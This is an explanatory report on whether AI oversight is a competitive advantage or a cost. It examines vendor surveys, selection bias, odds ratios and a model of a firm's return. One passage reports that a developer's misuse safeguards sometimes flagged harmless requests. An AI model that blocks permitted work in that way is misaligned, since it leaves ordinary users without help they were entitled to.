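# Is AI Oversight a Competitive Advantage or a Cost? The Evidence

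## What is claimed, and what would test it

Oversight infrastructure is the people, tools and procedures that test, monitor, approve, limit or stop an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Companies that build AI pay for it, as do companies that use AI, such as shops, banks and hospitals. The law now requires some of this oversight, but much of the rest is voluntary, and people in the industry disagree about what a firm gets for the money. Software vendors, consultants and some AI developers argue that oversight pays for itself because it helps a firm launch sooner and sell more. Others treat it as a cost and expect a competitor who skips it to win.

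People disagree partly because "oversight" is a broad term. It covers both testing a chatbot so that it doesn't quote the wrong price and holding back a model that could help someone attack a power grid. There is no reason to expect the two to have the same effect on profits.

### Two examples

Suppose a retailer deploys a customer-service agent, an AI system that can take actions such as issuing refunds as well as answer questions. Such uses are common. Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026), which draws on usage data from the software company's customers, reports that 40% of the top uses of AI concern customer experience and engagement. Before launch, the retailer's staff run the agent on a few hundred old conversations and count the wrong answers. They add software between the agent and the payment system to hold any refund above $100 until an employee approves it. They log every action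 the agent takes, and someone has the authority to switch it off and knows how to do so.

A frontier AI company, which develops the most capable general-purpose models, does similar work on a larger scale and has to consider strangers as well as customers. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products, released that November, share one underlying model. Fable is open to anyone and has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card, the document in which a developer describes its tests of a model. It covers biological threats, cyberattacks and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack an agent), as well as a report on the model's capabilities by METR, an outside evaluator.

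OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which the company has since overhauled, illustrates how a company can make decisions after the tests. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them.

### Three claims and their opposite

People who call oversight an advantage tend to make three claims together, though each could be true while the others are false.

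The boldest claim is about speed. Dataiku, a company that sells AI governance software, argues that if developers record where their data came from as they build, and test continuously, reviewers have nothing to reconstruct at the end, and weeks of review shrink to hours. It says teams also avoid rebuilding a product after a failed audit, and the tenth agent costs about as much to govern as the first. Dataiku concedes that a review added only at the end does slow a project down. Its main evidence is the Databricks finding that companies using AI governance tools put over 12 times more AI projects into production.

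Another claim is that oversight wins customers or lets a firm charge more. In *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, Kahn (2025) reports Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that businesses value trust and reliability. A Salesforce executive told Kahn that customers in finance and health care had pushed for closer ties with Anthropic because they thought its model more secure. Fortune (2026) repeats Amodei's view that putting safety first reassures corporate buyers, but suggests that the talk of danger may be part of the company's problem. The evidence on price is less clear, because Kahn found most businesses willing to pay extra for a small gain in accuracy, which is not quite the same as safety.

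The last claim is that oversight avoids losses from lawsuits, fines, outages and a ruined reputation. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who do this work inside companies. When these people ask their leaders for money, they commonly appeal to reputation, customer trust and lower legal risk. Leaders can be hard to persuade because a budget shows the spending but not the lawsuits that were avoided.

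The opposing view is that oversight adds cost and delay that rivals avoid. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argued that in a rush to release products, firms that follow rigorous safety procedures will be slower and may lose out. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. More than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that firms give responsible-AI work low priority, and many describe leaders pushing back when it costs money or delays a launch.

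Hardly anyone disputes that oversight has a cost. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing under OpenAI's new controls at 20% during development and predicts longer release cycles. People disagree about whether rivals escape the cost. OpenAI allowed for that possibility in April 2025, when The Decoder reported that it had reserved the option to adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk did not rise.

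### Four kinds of oversight

To predict whether a firm will pay for an oversight measure, it helps more to know who benefits from it than how much safety it provides. It is useful to distinguish four kinds of measure. Quality checks make the product work better for its buyer. Proof for outsiders lets customers, insurers or regulators verify a claim. Protection of third parties prevents harm to people who are neither buyer nor seller. Restraint means delaying, limiting or withholding a model or product for safety reasons.

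| Kind | At the retailer | At the frontier AI company | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality checks | Testing the agent on old conversations | Measuring how often the model invents facts | The buyer, and the firm through sales |
| Proof for outsiders | An audit to show to an insurer | A capability report by an outside evaluator | Buyers who cannot check for themselves, and careful firms that can now prove their care |
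| Protection of third parties | Stopping the agent from spreading falsehoods about a named person | Refusing to help with cyberattacks or pathogens | People outside the sale |
| Restraint | Leaving refunds to staff until the tests improve | Postponing a launch, or limiting it to vetted users | Mostly the public, and sometimes rivals, who gain time |

Many of the terms used in AI oversight fit into this table. Bengio and colleagues describe a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. It counts as proof for outsiders when the firm shows it to them. An if-then commitment is a promise to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain level of capability, and it can bind a firm to restraint.

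Proof for outsiders has the most obvious commercial use. An analyst quoted by CIO Dive in May 2026 said that large companies already favour vendors who can demonstrate disciplined testing, and that even a voluntary federal review could speed up purchasing from them. This is only an opinion, though an informed one. The same documents can also be written for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, relates the company's practices to Californian and European law and refers to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Where the law requires such a document, the work behind it no longer counts as voluntary safety investment, meaning spending or restraint beyond what law or contract requires.

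One measure can belong to two kinds and have opposite effects on the firm's finances. When Anthropic launched an earlier Fable model in June 2026, it set the misuse safeguards cautiously so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests, though they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. They therefore inconvenienced some ordinary customers to protect other people, but also let the company release the model sooner.

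### The firm's sum

A firm deciding whether to buy a measure can add up five terms:

N = G + D + L − C − W

N is the private return, what the measure earns or saves the firm that pays for it. G is the gain from speed, such as less rework. D is the gain in demand, from more customers or higher prices. L is the expected loss avoided. C is the direct cost in staff, software and computing, and W is the cost of delay, the profit that the firm forgoes by waiting. A single measure can produce both G and W. For example, a retailer that spends six weeks building a set of tests may launch its first agent late and its next five early.

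The term L needs a line of its own:

L = (p₀ − p₁) × H

Here p₀ is the chance of a serious incident without the measure, p₁ is the chance with it, and H is what the incident would cost the firm. *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* (2025) builds a fuller framework on similar lines and stresses that AI removes some operational risks while adding new ones. The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are hard to estimate. Bengio and colleagues judge the evidence on how well risk management works in practice to be limited, so p₁ is largely guesswork.

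This example uses invented numbers to show how much the value of oversight depends on the firm. Firm A sells AI customer-service agents to banks. Firm B is a young company that sells a low-priced agent to small shops, in a market where the first decent product wins most of the customers. Both are considering the same tests and a rule that a human must approve large refunds. At either firm, these measures together would cut the yearly chance of a serious incident from 10% to 4%. Amounts are in thousands of dollars a year.

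| Term | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from speed (G) | 60 | 60 |
| Gain in demand (D) | 150 | 0 |
| Expected loss avoided (L) | 0.06 × 3,000 = 180 | 0.06 × 500 = 30 |
| Direct cost (C) | −200 | −200 |
| Cost of delay (W) | −50 | −150 |
| Private return (N) | 140 | −260 |

The measure prevents the same number of incidents at both firms, but Firm B loses money on it because its customers do not ask for proof, it loses business when it is late, and it can lose only 500 before it closes.

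### Who gains, and compared with what

Firm B's calculation leaves out losses to other people. Suppose an incident there would also cost outsiders 6,000 that they could never recover. Cutting the chance by six percentage points is then worth 360 to them. The social return, which is the private return plus the benefits to everyone else, is −260 + 360 = 100. Society would gain from the measure, but Firm B would lose money by buying it. Bengio and colleagues give a real example of this market failure: when someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim suffers harm that the product's price doesn't reflect.

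Some of the 150 that Firm B would lose by waiting would go to a faster rival, so society would lose less than the firm. Firm A's new contracts may also be business taken from other firms. Harm to outsiders therefore accounts for only part of the pressure to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into three parts: the lower weight firms give to the future, the harm others bear, and the contest with rivals.

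Every term in the sum is also a difference between what happens to a firm with the oversight measure and what would have happened to the same firm without it. Nobody can observe the second outcome, which is called the counterfactual. Comparing firms that have oversight with firms that lack it is a poor substitute, because firms that choose oversight also differ from the others in other ways.

It is hard to tell, for example, how much Anthropic's emphasis on safety explains its success with business customers. Kahn credits that emphasis, but says in the same article that Claude wins customers largely by doing better at tasks such as coding. Separating the two explanations would require a comparable company whose models code equally well but which does less safety work. Anthropic's executives reply that reliability and safety are almost inseparable. If they are right, the sales are evidence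 that quality checks are profitable, but much weaker evidence that restraint is.

### Why an advantage needs a rival

Suppose all of Firm A's competitors adopt the same tests. Banks come to expect the results from every supplier, and a supplier without them loses 150 in contracts. The tests still return 140 to Firm A, because it would otherwise be the only firm without them, but no firm has gained an edge. A measure can therefore be profitable for every firm in an industry without giving any of them a competitive advantage, so "oversight pays" and "oversight is a competitive advantage" need different evidence.

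Even a real advantage may not last. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Kahn that whether a model does what the user asked should not set one supplier apart from another, though at the time it did. She said it had "always been table stakes" for Anthropic.

The same reasoning applies to costs. An expense that every rival must bear lowers profits or raises prices without putting any one firm behind. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* summarises an economic model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which firms can prefer a slower, safer race but find it hard to slow down alone. On that account, an AI company may ask for regulation partly because common rules would ease the pressure to give up safety to keep pace.

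### What each kind of evidence can show

No single method fills in the whole sum.

- Surveys and platform data show whether firms with more oversight also launch more projects or report better returns.
- Economic theory shows when a profit-seeking firm would pay for safety, given assumptions about its rivals, its buyers and its legal liability.
- Controlled experiments show whether a safeguard or an inspection caused a change, in the setting where researchers tried it.
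- The history of software testing shows whether checking work made delivery faster in a closely related trade.
- The history of car safety shows when buyers paid for protection and when manufacturers waited for the law.
- Event studies, which compare a share price's movement around an accident with what the wider market predicts, show how much investors expected the accident to cost the company.
- The conduct of frontier AI companies shows what their leaders chose when safety and speed pulled apart, though there are few such companies to compare.

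The supply is lopsided. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and two ran controlled experiments.

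## Vendor surveys and platform data

Most of the figures in favour of oversight come from companies that earn money from it. Databricks sells a data platform that includes governance tools. Gartner, the research firm that published *Regular AI System Assessments Triple the Likelihood of High GenAI Value* (2025), advises companies on buying such tools. EY (2025) and PwC (2025), which surveyed executives, sell consulting and assurance. Schellman (2026) audits companies and certifies them under ISO 42001. Domino Data Lab, whose survey Computer Weekly covers in *Domino Data Lab*, sells a platform for building and running AI models.

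The surveys in which governance slows firms down have sponsors too. Zapier's *The ultimate enterprise AI governance report* (2026) comes from a company that sells workflow automation, AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) from a seller of data security and governance software, and Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) from an accounting and advisory firm. A vendor can use either result to argue that firms should buy more governance if it speeds them up, or a better kind if it slows them down.

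| Source | Who, and when | Main figure |
|---|---|---|
| Databricks | Usage records of over 20,000 customers, November 2024 to October 2025 | Users of governance tools put over 12 times more AI projects into production; users of evaluation tools, nearly 6 times more |
| Gartner | 360 respondents at organisations with at least 250 staff, May to June 2025 | Organisations that regularly assess their AI systems were over 3 times likelier to get high value from generative AI |
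| EY | 975 top executives at companies with over $1 billion in revenue, summer 2025 | Those with real-time monitoring were 34% likelier to see better revenue growth and 65% likelier to see better cost savings |
| PwC | 310 US business leaders, September to October 2025 | 58% linked responsible AI to better returns and efficiency |
| Schellman | 525 US professionals at companies with over $100 million in revenue, April to May 2026 | 78% of firms with mature governance had agents in production, against 22% of those with developing governance |
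| Computer Weekly, on Domino | Organisations in several regions, including 148 UK respondents, 2026 | 75% of those with fully integrated governance reported much faster delivery, against 23% where governance was falling behind |
| Zapier | 100 leaders and 100 practitioners at companies with over 1,000 staff, early 2026 | 99% of leaders reported delays from governance or risk reviews |
| AvePoint | 750 people responsible for data or AI, 2026 | 86% had delayed AI agents, by 5.9 months on average |
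| Grant Thornton | 950 senior business leaders, February to March 2026 | 46% blamed governance or compliance for AI that underperformed |

### A twelvefold difference

The Databricks figure is the largest, and its strength is that it rests on records of what customers did rather than on what executives remember. But it is unclear what the figure compares. The methodology page gives the dates and explains that Databricks counts "active, engaged customers", but it defines neither a project nor the companies in the comparison group. A project might be a service that millions of people use or a small internal tool. SiliconANGLE's *Databricks reports finds surge in AI agent adoption despite governance bottlenecks* (2026) gives two different baselines, comparing users of governance tools with "the average firm" and users of evaluation tools with firms that don't use them. The customers also range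 from startups to some of the world's largest enterprises, and the report mentions no adjustment for size.

The sevenfold growth in AI governance that Databricks reports is growth in the use of its own AI Gateway, a product that sets guardrails and rate limits on AI systems. This measure would miss a bank that has a strict review board but uses another supplier's software, and it would include a company that turned on the Gateway only to limit its traffic.

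Firms also have more use for a tool of this sort once they have AI systems running. Craig Wiley, a senior director at Databricks, told SiliconANGLE that governance tends to trail adoption, because organisations start to worry about it once they have built enough for things to get "nerve-wracking". This is hard to reconcile with the Databricks report, which calls governance a precondition for deploying agents at scale and concludes that governance and evaluation tools "have proven to be key drivers" of production. If Wiley is right about the order, a large gap would appear even if the tools did nothing for speed. Databricks also accepts that its data cannot be statistically projected to all enterprises, though Wiley thought the customer base was large enough to make the findings broadly meaningful.

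### What counts as governance

Some surveys define governance so broadly that it includes the success it is supposed to explain. Gartner recommends five governance practices, one of which is to expand the use of generative AI safely. Organisations that no longer limited it to low-risk uses and trusted staff were 3.3 times more likely to report higher value. But firms usually expand a tool because they already find it valuable. The figures are lower for measures that a firm could buy or introduce from scratch, at 1.9 times for governance products from outside suppliers and 1.7 times for ethics training.

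Gartner's main finding concerns regular assessments of "performance and compliance", which combines two kinds of oversight. A retailer that checks whether its chatbot quotes the right price and a lender that checks whether its model complies with the law would both report doing these assessments. The retailer's check improves the product directly, but the lender's may not. Kjell Carlsson, the Gartner analyst who presented the results, said that some practices only reduce risk and support legal compliance, while others also add value.

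Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) draws on the same 360 respondents and reports that organisations with AI governance platforms were 3.4 times more likely to achieve "high effectiveness in AI governance". That outcome measures governance, not revenue or speed, so the figure gives a firm no reason to expect a profit. Gartner published it alongside a forecast that spending on AI governance would reach $492 million in 2026 and pass $1 billion by 2030.

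Domino's survey has a similar problem. Fully governed organisations were 3.9 times as likely as partly governed ones to have reached "governed agentic deployment", which is close to true by definition. The survey's finding on delivery speed is more useful because speed is a separate outcome, although respondents rated their own governance and speed.

Self-rating matters most in Schellman's survey, where companies described the maturity of their own governance, for which there is no common scale. Of those surveyed, 27% called their programmes fully mature. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 leaders in 24 countries, and 21% reported mature governance for AI agents. In *Control* (2026), a survey by the content management software company Box, 73% reported "established or advanced" governance frameworks, up from 24% a year earlier. The share may really have tripled among the firms Box surveyed, but respondents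 may also apply these labels generously.

Schellman also draws a conclusion that its own numbers don't support. It found that 74% of respondents believed they could pass an AI compliance audit, and its headline says that only 27% "actually are" ready. But nobody audited the respondents. The 27% is the share who called their governance fully mature, and a firm can pass an audit even if it thinks its programme is not yet fully mature.

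The comparison of 78% with 22% also leaves out what must be a middle group of firms. Across the whole sample, 46% had agents in production. If 27% of firms are mature and 78% of those have agents, then about 34% of the remaining firms must have them, well above the 22% for firms with developing governance. Mature firms were therefore about 2.3 times as likely as all other firms to have agents in production, rather than the 3.5 times implied by comparing them only with firms with developing governance.

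State of AI's *Everything You've Been Told About AI Governance Slowing You Down Is Wrong* (2026) notes that the full Schellman report gives this result one sentence and no chart. The article lists good reasons for caution, including the sponsor's interest and the possibility that good management explains both governance and deployment. It still says that nothing in the survey supports the idea that governance holds agents back. But it also reports that 32% of companies with agents have a person review every action an agent takes, and argues that such deployments can't grow. Schellman is more careful, writing that strong governance "may signal" that an organization is better equipped to use AI.

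### What the questions asked

PwC reports that organisations investing in responsible AI "are realizing measurable returns". The 58% comes from a question that asked respondents what they "think are the biggest benefits organizations can gain" from responsible AI and governance, and let them tick as many answers as they liked. Because the question concerned organisations in general, an executive whose company had no such programme could truthfully tick "improved return on AI investment". In PwC's *Driving value through Responsible AI*, the head of its US AI assurance business describes the finding more accurately, as a belief that these initiatives "can enhance" returns.

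EY did ask about results at the respondents' own companies, and its release describes their link with governance as a correlation. But EY relied on executives' accounts of their companies' controls, and when it asked those executives to pick the right controls for five AI risks, only 12% answered correctly on average. Chief risk officers did slightly worse. EY's loss figures are also hard to use because almost every company (99%) reported losing money to AI-related risks, leaving very few without losses to compare them with.

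The meaning of Grant Thornton's 46% depends on the word "barriers". According to Journal of Accountancy's *AI and governance issues*, leaders could choose up to three organisational factors behind AI that underperformed or failed, and the most common choice was "governance or compliance barriers", followed by insufficient training at 31%. Grant Thornton's report calls these barriers "failures". A barrier might be a missing policy, as the firm assumes, but it might equally be a committee that takes three months to reply. The industry findings are ambiguous in the same way. Half of the banks chose this answer, which Grant Thornton attributes to immature governance. The firm also suggests that the regulatory or compliance uncertainty that 55% of technology leaders named as a barrier to scaling was often caused by a lack of internal governance, not outside regulation.

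The report that gives the 46% figure also quotes Tom Puthiyamadam, a managing partner, as saying that leaders who invested in governance "are moving faster". The main evidence for this is that 58% of companies with fully integrated AI reported revenue growth from it, compared with 15% of those still running pilots. That comparison groups companies by their progress with AI rather than the quality of their governance. The integrated firms were also far more confident of passing an audit (74% against 7%), so governance and integration are associated. Grant Thornton adds that these are the same organisations at different stages of one process, but a single survey cannot track companies over time.

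Insurers don't fit Grant Thornton's argument well. Their revenue growth from AI was among the strongest in its survey, with a figure of 52%, yet only 24% were confident that their controls would pass an independent review, compared with 22% across all industries.

### A simulated return

PwC has also estimated the value of responsible AI with a simulation instead of a survey. In *Quantifying the value of Responsible AI*, Golbin-Blumenfeld, Bernard and De Lallo (2025) simulated two sets of hypothetical companies over five years. One set spent just enough to comply with its industry's rules, and the other spent an additional 10% of its AI budget on a fuller programme. Across tens of thousands of scenarios, the companies that spent more had valuations up to 4% higher, revenues up to 3.5% higher and up to 50% fewer incidents. The gains were smaller in heavily regulated industries, where companies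 already have to do more to comply.

One of the model's 22 variables is how effective responsible AI is, so the result partly follows from what the modellers assumed. Their estimate of how often things go wrong also depends heavily on assumptions. They divided the 233 incidents reported to a public database in 2024 by about a million organisations that use AI, which gives roughly 0.02% a year. They then assumed that only one in ten publicised incidents reaches the database and that unpublicised incidents are ten times as common as publicised ones, which raised the rate to 2%.

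Any estimate of the losses that oversight avoids depends heavily on the incident rate chosen. If a programme halves a 2% annual risk, it saves an expected 1% of the cost of an incident each year. Halving a 0.02% risk saves a hundredth as much. The real rate is surely higher than the reported one, but nobody knows by how much. The simulated companies also gained from a "trust halo", which raised their value even when no incident occurred, so part of the return depends on assumptions about trust rather than on the incident rate. Golbin-Blumenfeld and colleagues describe the results as perhaps "directional rather than exact", which seems fair for the arithmetic, although the direction also depends on the inputs.

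### Surveys that find delay

Zapier's numbers look like the opposite of Schellman's. Almost all leaders (99%) reported delays, and 93% said governance constraints stop AI projects from reaching production "at least occasionally". Two thirds of the practitioners (managers and senior technical staff) said governance delays added nine or more hours to their monthly workload.

These questions set a low bar. A leader who had seen one short delay could not accurately answer "never", and a company that had stopped a single bad project would count towards the 93%, even if stopping it was the right decision. Still, 49% of leaders said delays happen frequently or almost always, but only 2% said that teams usually respond by pausing or abandoning the project. Most leaders (61%) preferred slower adoption with stronger controls to faster adoption with more risk.

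Zapier also emphasizes a gap between practitioners and leaders, reporting that 79% of practitioners see a trade-off between speed and risk, compared with 53% of leaders. Some of the gap may come from the wording, because practitioners responded to a statement that governance "frequently forces tradeoffs", while leaders responded to one about being forced to trade speed for safety.

Companies in AvePoint's survey delayed their agents for another reason, problems with data security or data management, such as the danger that an agent would expose confidential files. Suppose a hospital finds that its new agent can open every patient's record, and spends six months fixing the permissions. One could blame the delay on oversight, since a careless hospital would have launched anyway, but AvePoint blames a lack of oversight, since a hospital with its permissions in order would have had nothing to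 fix. Both explanations fit, and the survey's results don't show which is right. The survey may also overstate the typical delay. Osterman Research ran it for AvePoint and describes it in *The State of AI 2026* (2026), and AvePoint's report divides the respondents almost equally between health care, finance and government, which all hold sensitive data.

AvePoint found that 72% of organisations that were "very confident" of preventing unauthorised access to data had suffered at least one such incident involving AI in the past year. Even among the most confident group, the figure was 62%. This is a reason to be wary of any survey that measures governance by asking companies how good theirs is.

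### How both results can be true

Suppose a bank launches 20 AI agents in a year, each after a three-week wait for its review board, while a rival with no board launches two. Comparing the two firms would make governance look like a tenfold advantage. If Zapier surveyed the bank, its leaders would join the 99% who report delays. Both findings would be accurate, but neither would show how many agents the bank would have launched without the board.

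Survey answers also depend on the respondent's job. EY surveyed only top executives, and Grant Thornton's respondents were also senior. When Zapier asked how teams deal with governance delays, leaders most often said that teams wait for approval (44%), while practitioners most often said that teams put exceptions or temporary controls in place (45%). Executives may believe that teams are following an orderly process when engineers are working around the delays.

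The form of the oversight probably explains more. Even firms that sell governance advice concede that some governance slows companies down. PwC warns that committees become a bottleneck if they must review every AI system, and Grant Thornton writes that central review bodies get overwhelmed and slow the business "without actually reducing risk". In Zapier's survey, practitioners named waiting for reviews, approvals or escalations as the largest source of daily friction, and 96% of leaders agreed that building governance into tools and workflows helps teams move faster.

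PwC's *Want ROI from AI?*, a survey of 1,217 senior executives in October and November 2025, provides some support for this. Companies with the best financial results from AI were more likely than others to have a documented responsible AI framework (64% against 39%). They were also 2.8 times as likely to say that AI had increased the number of decisions made without human intervention. PwC says they use standard templates and quick checks for routine work, and a governance board reviews only the riskiest cases. But these companies also invested a share of revenue in AI that was 2.5 times as large, and were 2.4 times as likely to have a catalogue of reusable components, so the framework may be a sign of a well-run company rather than a cause of its results.

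The case for automated checks still rests more on belief than on evidence. Only 9% of the leaders Zapier surveyed picked embedded enforcement as something that had helped them scale AI so far, although practitioners ranked embedded controls second among the things that had helped. None of these surveys compares launch times under manual and automated review at similar firms. The design of oversight plausibly affects speed more than the amount does, but companies that sell automated controls have a commercial interest in that conclusion.

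### What practitioners tell researchers

Academic researchers have less commercial interest in the results than vendors do, though five of the nine people who wrote the review by Deng and colleagues work at Microsoft Research. The studies it covers are mostly small. Interview studies averaged 27 participants, and survey studies about 200. Only nine of the 161 studies included participants from Asia. But they give a closer view of the work behind the answer "yes, we assess our AI systems".

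That work has become more regular. In studies from before 2022, people often described testing a model for unfair treatment of different groups as improvised or done after a public complaint. More recent studies describe dedicated procedures and staff. But practitioners still often have to fit their checks into the product team's schedule, and some say this leaves time for only a shallow look. Others fear that the work is turning into box-ticking. In one of the studies, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify the model. Even so, their employers could truthfully tell Gartner that they conduct regular assessments.

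The review also modestly supports the claim that oversight can win customers. In two recent studies, work on making AI systems explain their outputs gained support inside companies once customers visibly asked for it. This suggests that oversight does increase demand for some products, although the evidence concerns what persuades managers, not how much extra customers paid.

Startups found it harder than large technology companies to check for bias. People at small firms told researchers that they saw the point of it, but that the pressure to survive left little room for it. The vendor surveys provide little evidence about such firms. Gartner surveyed only companies with at least 250 employees, Schellman at least 500 and Zapier at least 1,000, while EY surveyed only companies with more than $1 billion in revenue.

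## Why successful firms having more governance proves little

The surveys include few startups, but Databricks' customers include both startups and some of the world's largest companies. A large bank runs more AI projects than a ten-person startup and has more reason to buy software to supervise them. Users of governance tools could therefore have many more projects in production even if the tools did nothing. This is a selection effect, a difference between groups that arises because different kinds of firms choose to join them.

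### What the gap consists of

The online textbook chapter *Selection Problem* splits any observed difference between users and non-users into two parts. Applied to a governance tool, the split is:

E[Y | D = 1] − E[Y | D = 0] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | D = 1] + (E[Y₀ | D = 1] − E[Y₀ | D = 0])

- D is 1 for a firm that uses the tool and 0 for a firm that doesn't.
- Y is the number of AI projects the firm has in production.
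- Y₁ is the number the firm would have with the tool, and Y₀ is the number it would have without it. Only one of the two ever happens.
- E means the average, and the vertical bar means "among firms where". E[Y₀ | D = 1] is therefore the average number of projects that the tool's users would have had if they had never adopted it.

The left side is the gap that a vendor can measure. The first term on the right is the tool's effect on the firms that adopted it, which is what a buyer wants to know. The bracketed term is the gap that would exist without the tool. Usage records cannot separate the two, however many customers they cover, because they don't show how the adopting firms would have done without the tool.

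In this invented example, the tool has no effect. Of 1,000 firms, 200 are large and run 24 AI projects each, while the other 800 are small and run one each. Among the large firms, 90% buy the tool, compared with 5% of the small ones.

| | Large firms | Small firms | Total projects | Average per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 180 | 40 | 4,360 | 19.8 |
| Non-buyers | 20 | 760 | 1,240 | 1.6 |

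Buyers have about 12.5 times as many projects as non-buyers, close to the figure Databricks reports. The gap of 18.2 projects per firm comes entirely from selection. Among large firms alone there is no gap, because each has 24 projects whether or not it bought the tool.

The example assumes that large firms are much more likely than small ones to buy the tool. If 60% of large firms and 20% of small ones bought it, the ratio would fall to about 3. But firms also differ by industry. Databricks reports that technology companies build nearly four times as many multi-agent systems, in which several agents work together, as companies in any other industry. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) attributes two thirds of advanced AI adoption among those large American companies in 2025 to the technology sector. If technology firms also buy more governance tools, that would widen the gap further.

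An analyst can adjust for size and industry, but not for things nobody recorded, such as the quality of a firm's engineers. Causal Inference: The Mixtape's *Unconfoundedness* chapter explains that a statistical model alone cannot remove selection bias. The analyst also needs to know how firms came to have a governance tool, and needs good reason to think that having it was unrelated to how many projects they would have launched without it.

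### When deployment comes first

Adopting AI can also lead firms to add governance, rather than the reverse, and Wiley's remark that governance tends to trail adoption suggests that this often happens among Databricks' customers. A retailer that launches six agents in the spring and buys monitoring software in the autumn would appear in a December survey as a firm with good governance and six agents. This retailer raises E[Y₀ | D = 1] in the formula, because it would have had the six agents without the software.

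A survey taken at one time cannot show whether governance or success came first, but following the same companies for years can help. HR Reporter's *Does success breed engaged employees or do engaged staff lead to success?* describes a 2003 University of Maryland study that tracked 35 companies over eight years. The researchers found that success led to satisfied employees more often than the reverse, contrary to what managers often assume.

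Leaving out firms that gave up on AI or closed can also distort the comparison, a problem known as survivorship bias. Suppose 100 firms adopt the same review procedure. Half launch agents, while the other half get stuck in reviews, give up on AI and cancel their governance software. A vendor that counts only active customers would find 50 firms, all with agents in production, and the procedure would appear never to fail. Survivorship bias can also hide the benefits of governance. If careless firms close after a serious accident, the careless firms that remain will make carelessness look safer than it is.

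A related mistake is to study only successful companies. *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance* (Rosenzweig, 2007) examines *In Search of Excellence*, a 1982 bestseller that identified eight practices common to 43 outstanding American companies. The book did not compare them with ordinary companies, which may have followed the same practices. Over the next five years, only a third of the 43 grew faster than the stock market. Of the 35 with profit data, 30 became less profitable. Lists of what "AI leaders" do have the same weakness when they leave out firms that did the same things and failed.

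### One person rating both cause and result

Rosenzweig mainly warns against the halo effect, the tendency to judge particular qualities from a general impression. People who know that a company is doing well tend to credit it with a good strategy, strong leaders and a healthy culture. When its profits fall, they find fault with the same strategy and leaders. He points out that observers praised Cisco, a maker of networking equipment, in the late 1990s for its skill in buying other companies, then criticized its acquisitions as sloppy after the technology bubble burst, though the company had changed little.

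The psychologist Barry Staw demonstrated the effect in an experiment. He told some groups that they had performed well and others that they had performed badly, although they had all done about equally well. Members of the supposedly successful groups remembered more cohesion, better communication and more openness to change.

In most of the AI surveys, one person reports on both the firm's governance and its results. An executive whose AI projects are going well may rate the firm's controls as more mature than an executive whose agents keep failing would rate identical controls. This would create a correlation between governance and success even if the controls made no difference. A larger survey would not remove this bias, because the errors lean in the same direction.

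Researchers can avoid the halo effect by measuring governance in ways that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the company's success. Rosenzweig accepts that the effect leaves some facts, such as turnover among top managers, largely untouched. For AI oversight, a researcher could count the tests a firm ran before each launch, or ask an outside auditor to score its controls without seeing its results. Databricks' usage records also avoid the halo effect, but they are still subject to the other problems.

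### Three times the odds

Some of the figures also sound larger than they are. Gartner's "over three times more likely" figure for regular assessments appears to be an odds ratio, which, when above one, is larger than the ratio of the probabilities. The chart caption in a copy of the release republished in Thailand labels the numbers as odds ratios.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. Suppose 40% of organisations that don't assess their systems get high value. Their odds are 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67. If the odds ratio is 3, organisations that do assess their systems have odds of 2, which is two successes for every failure, or a 67% chance. They are then 1.7 times as likely to get high value, which is a useful difference but much less than three times.

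For any starting share p, an odds ratio R makes the outcome R / (1 − p + pR) times as likely. With an odds ratio of 3, the result depends heavily on p:

| Share with high value among those that don't assess | Share among those that do | Times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 2.7 |
| 40% | 67% | 1.7 |
| 70% | 88% | 1.3 |

An odds ratio of 3 means roughly "three times as likely" only when the outcome is rare. Gartner's release doesn't give the baseline share, so readers can't convert the odds ratio to a ratio of likelihoods. If Gartner's 1.9 for governance products from outside suppliers is also an odds ratio, it would mean 1.4 times as likely at a 40% baseline.

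In Schellman's comparison of 78% with 22%, the first figure is 3.5 times the second, while the odds ratio is 12.6. Both are correct, but a reader who took 12.6 to mean "times as likely" would badly overestimate the difference.

### A wellness programme measured both ways

Researchers usually can't tell how much selection has distorted a comparison, because they don't know the true effect. *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, by Jones, Molitor and Reif, is a rare exception. It measures the effect of the same employee health programme with and without randomisation.

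The researchers invited 12,459 employees of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign to join the study, and 4,834 enrolled. A random draw gave 3,300 of them access to the programme, and the other 1,534 formed a control group. The programme offered a health screening, an online questionnaire about health risks, and activities such as tai chi and weight management classes, with paid time off and cash rewards. In the first year, 56% of those with access completed both the screening and the questionnaire.

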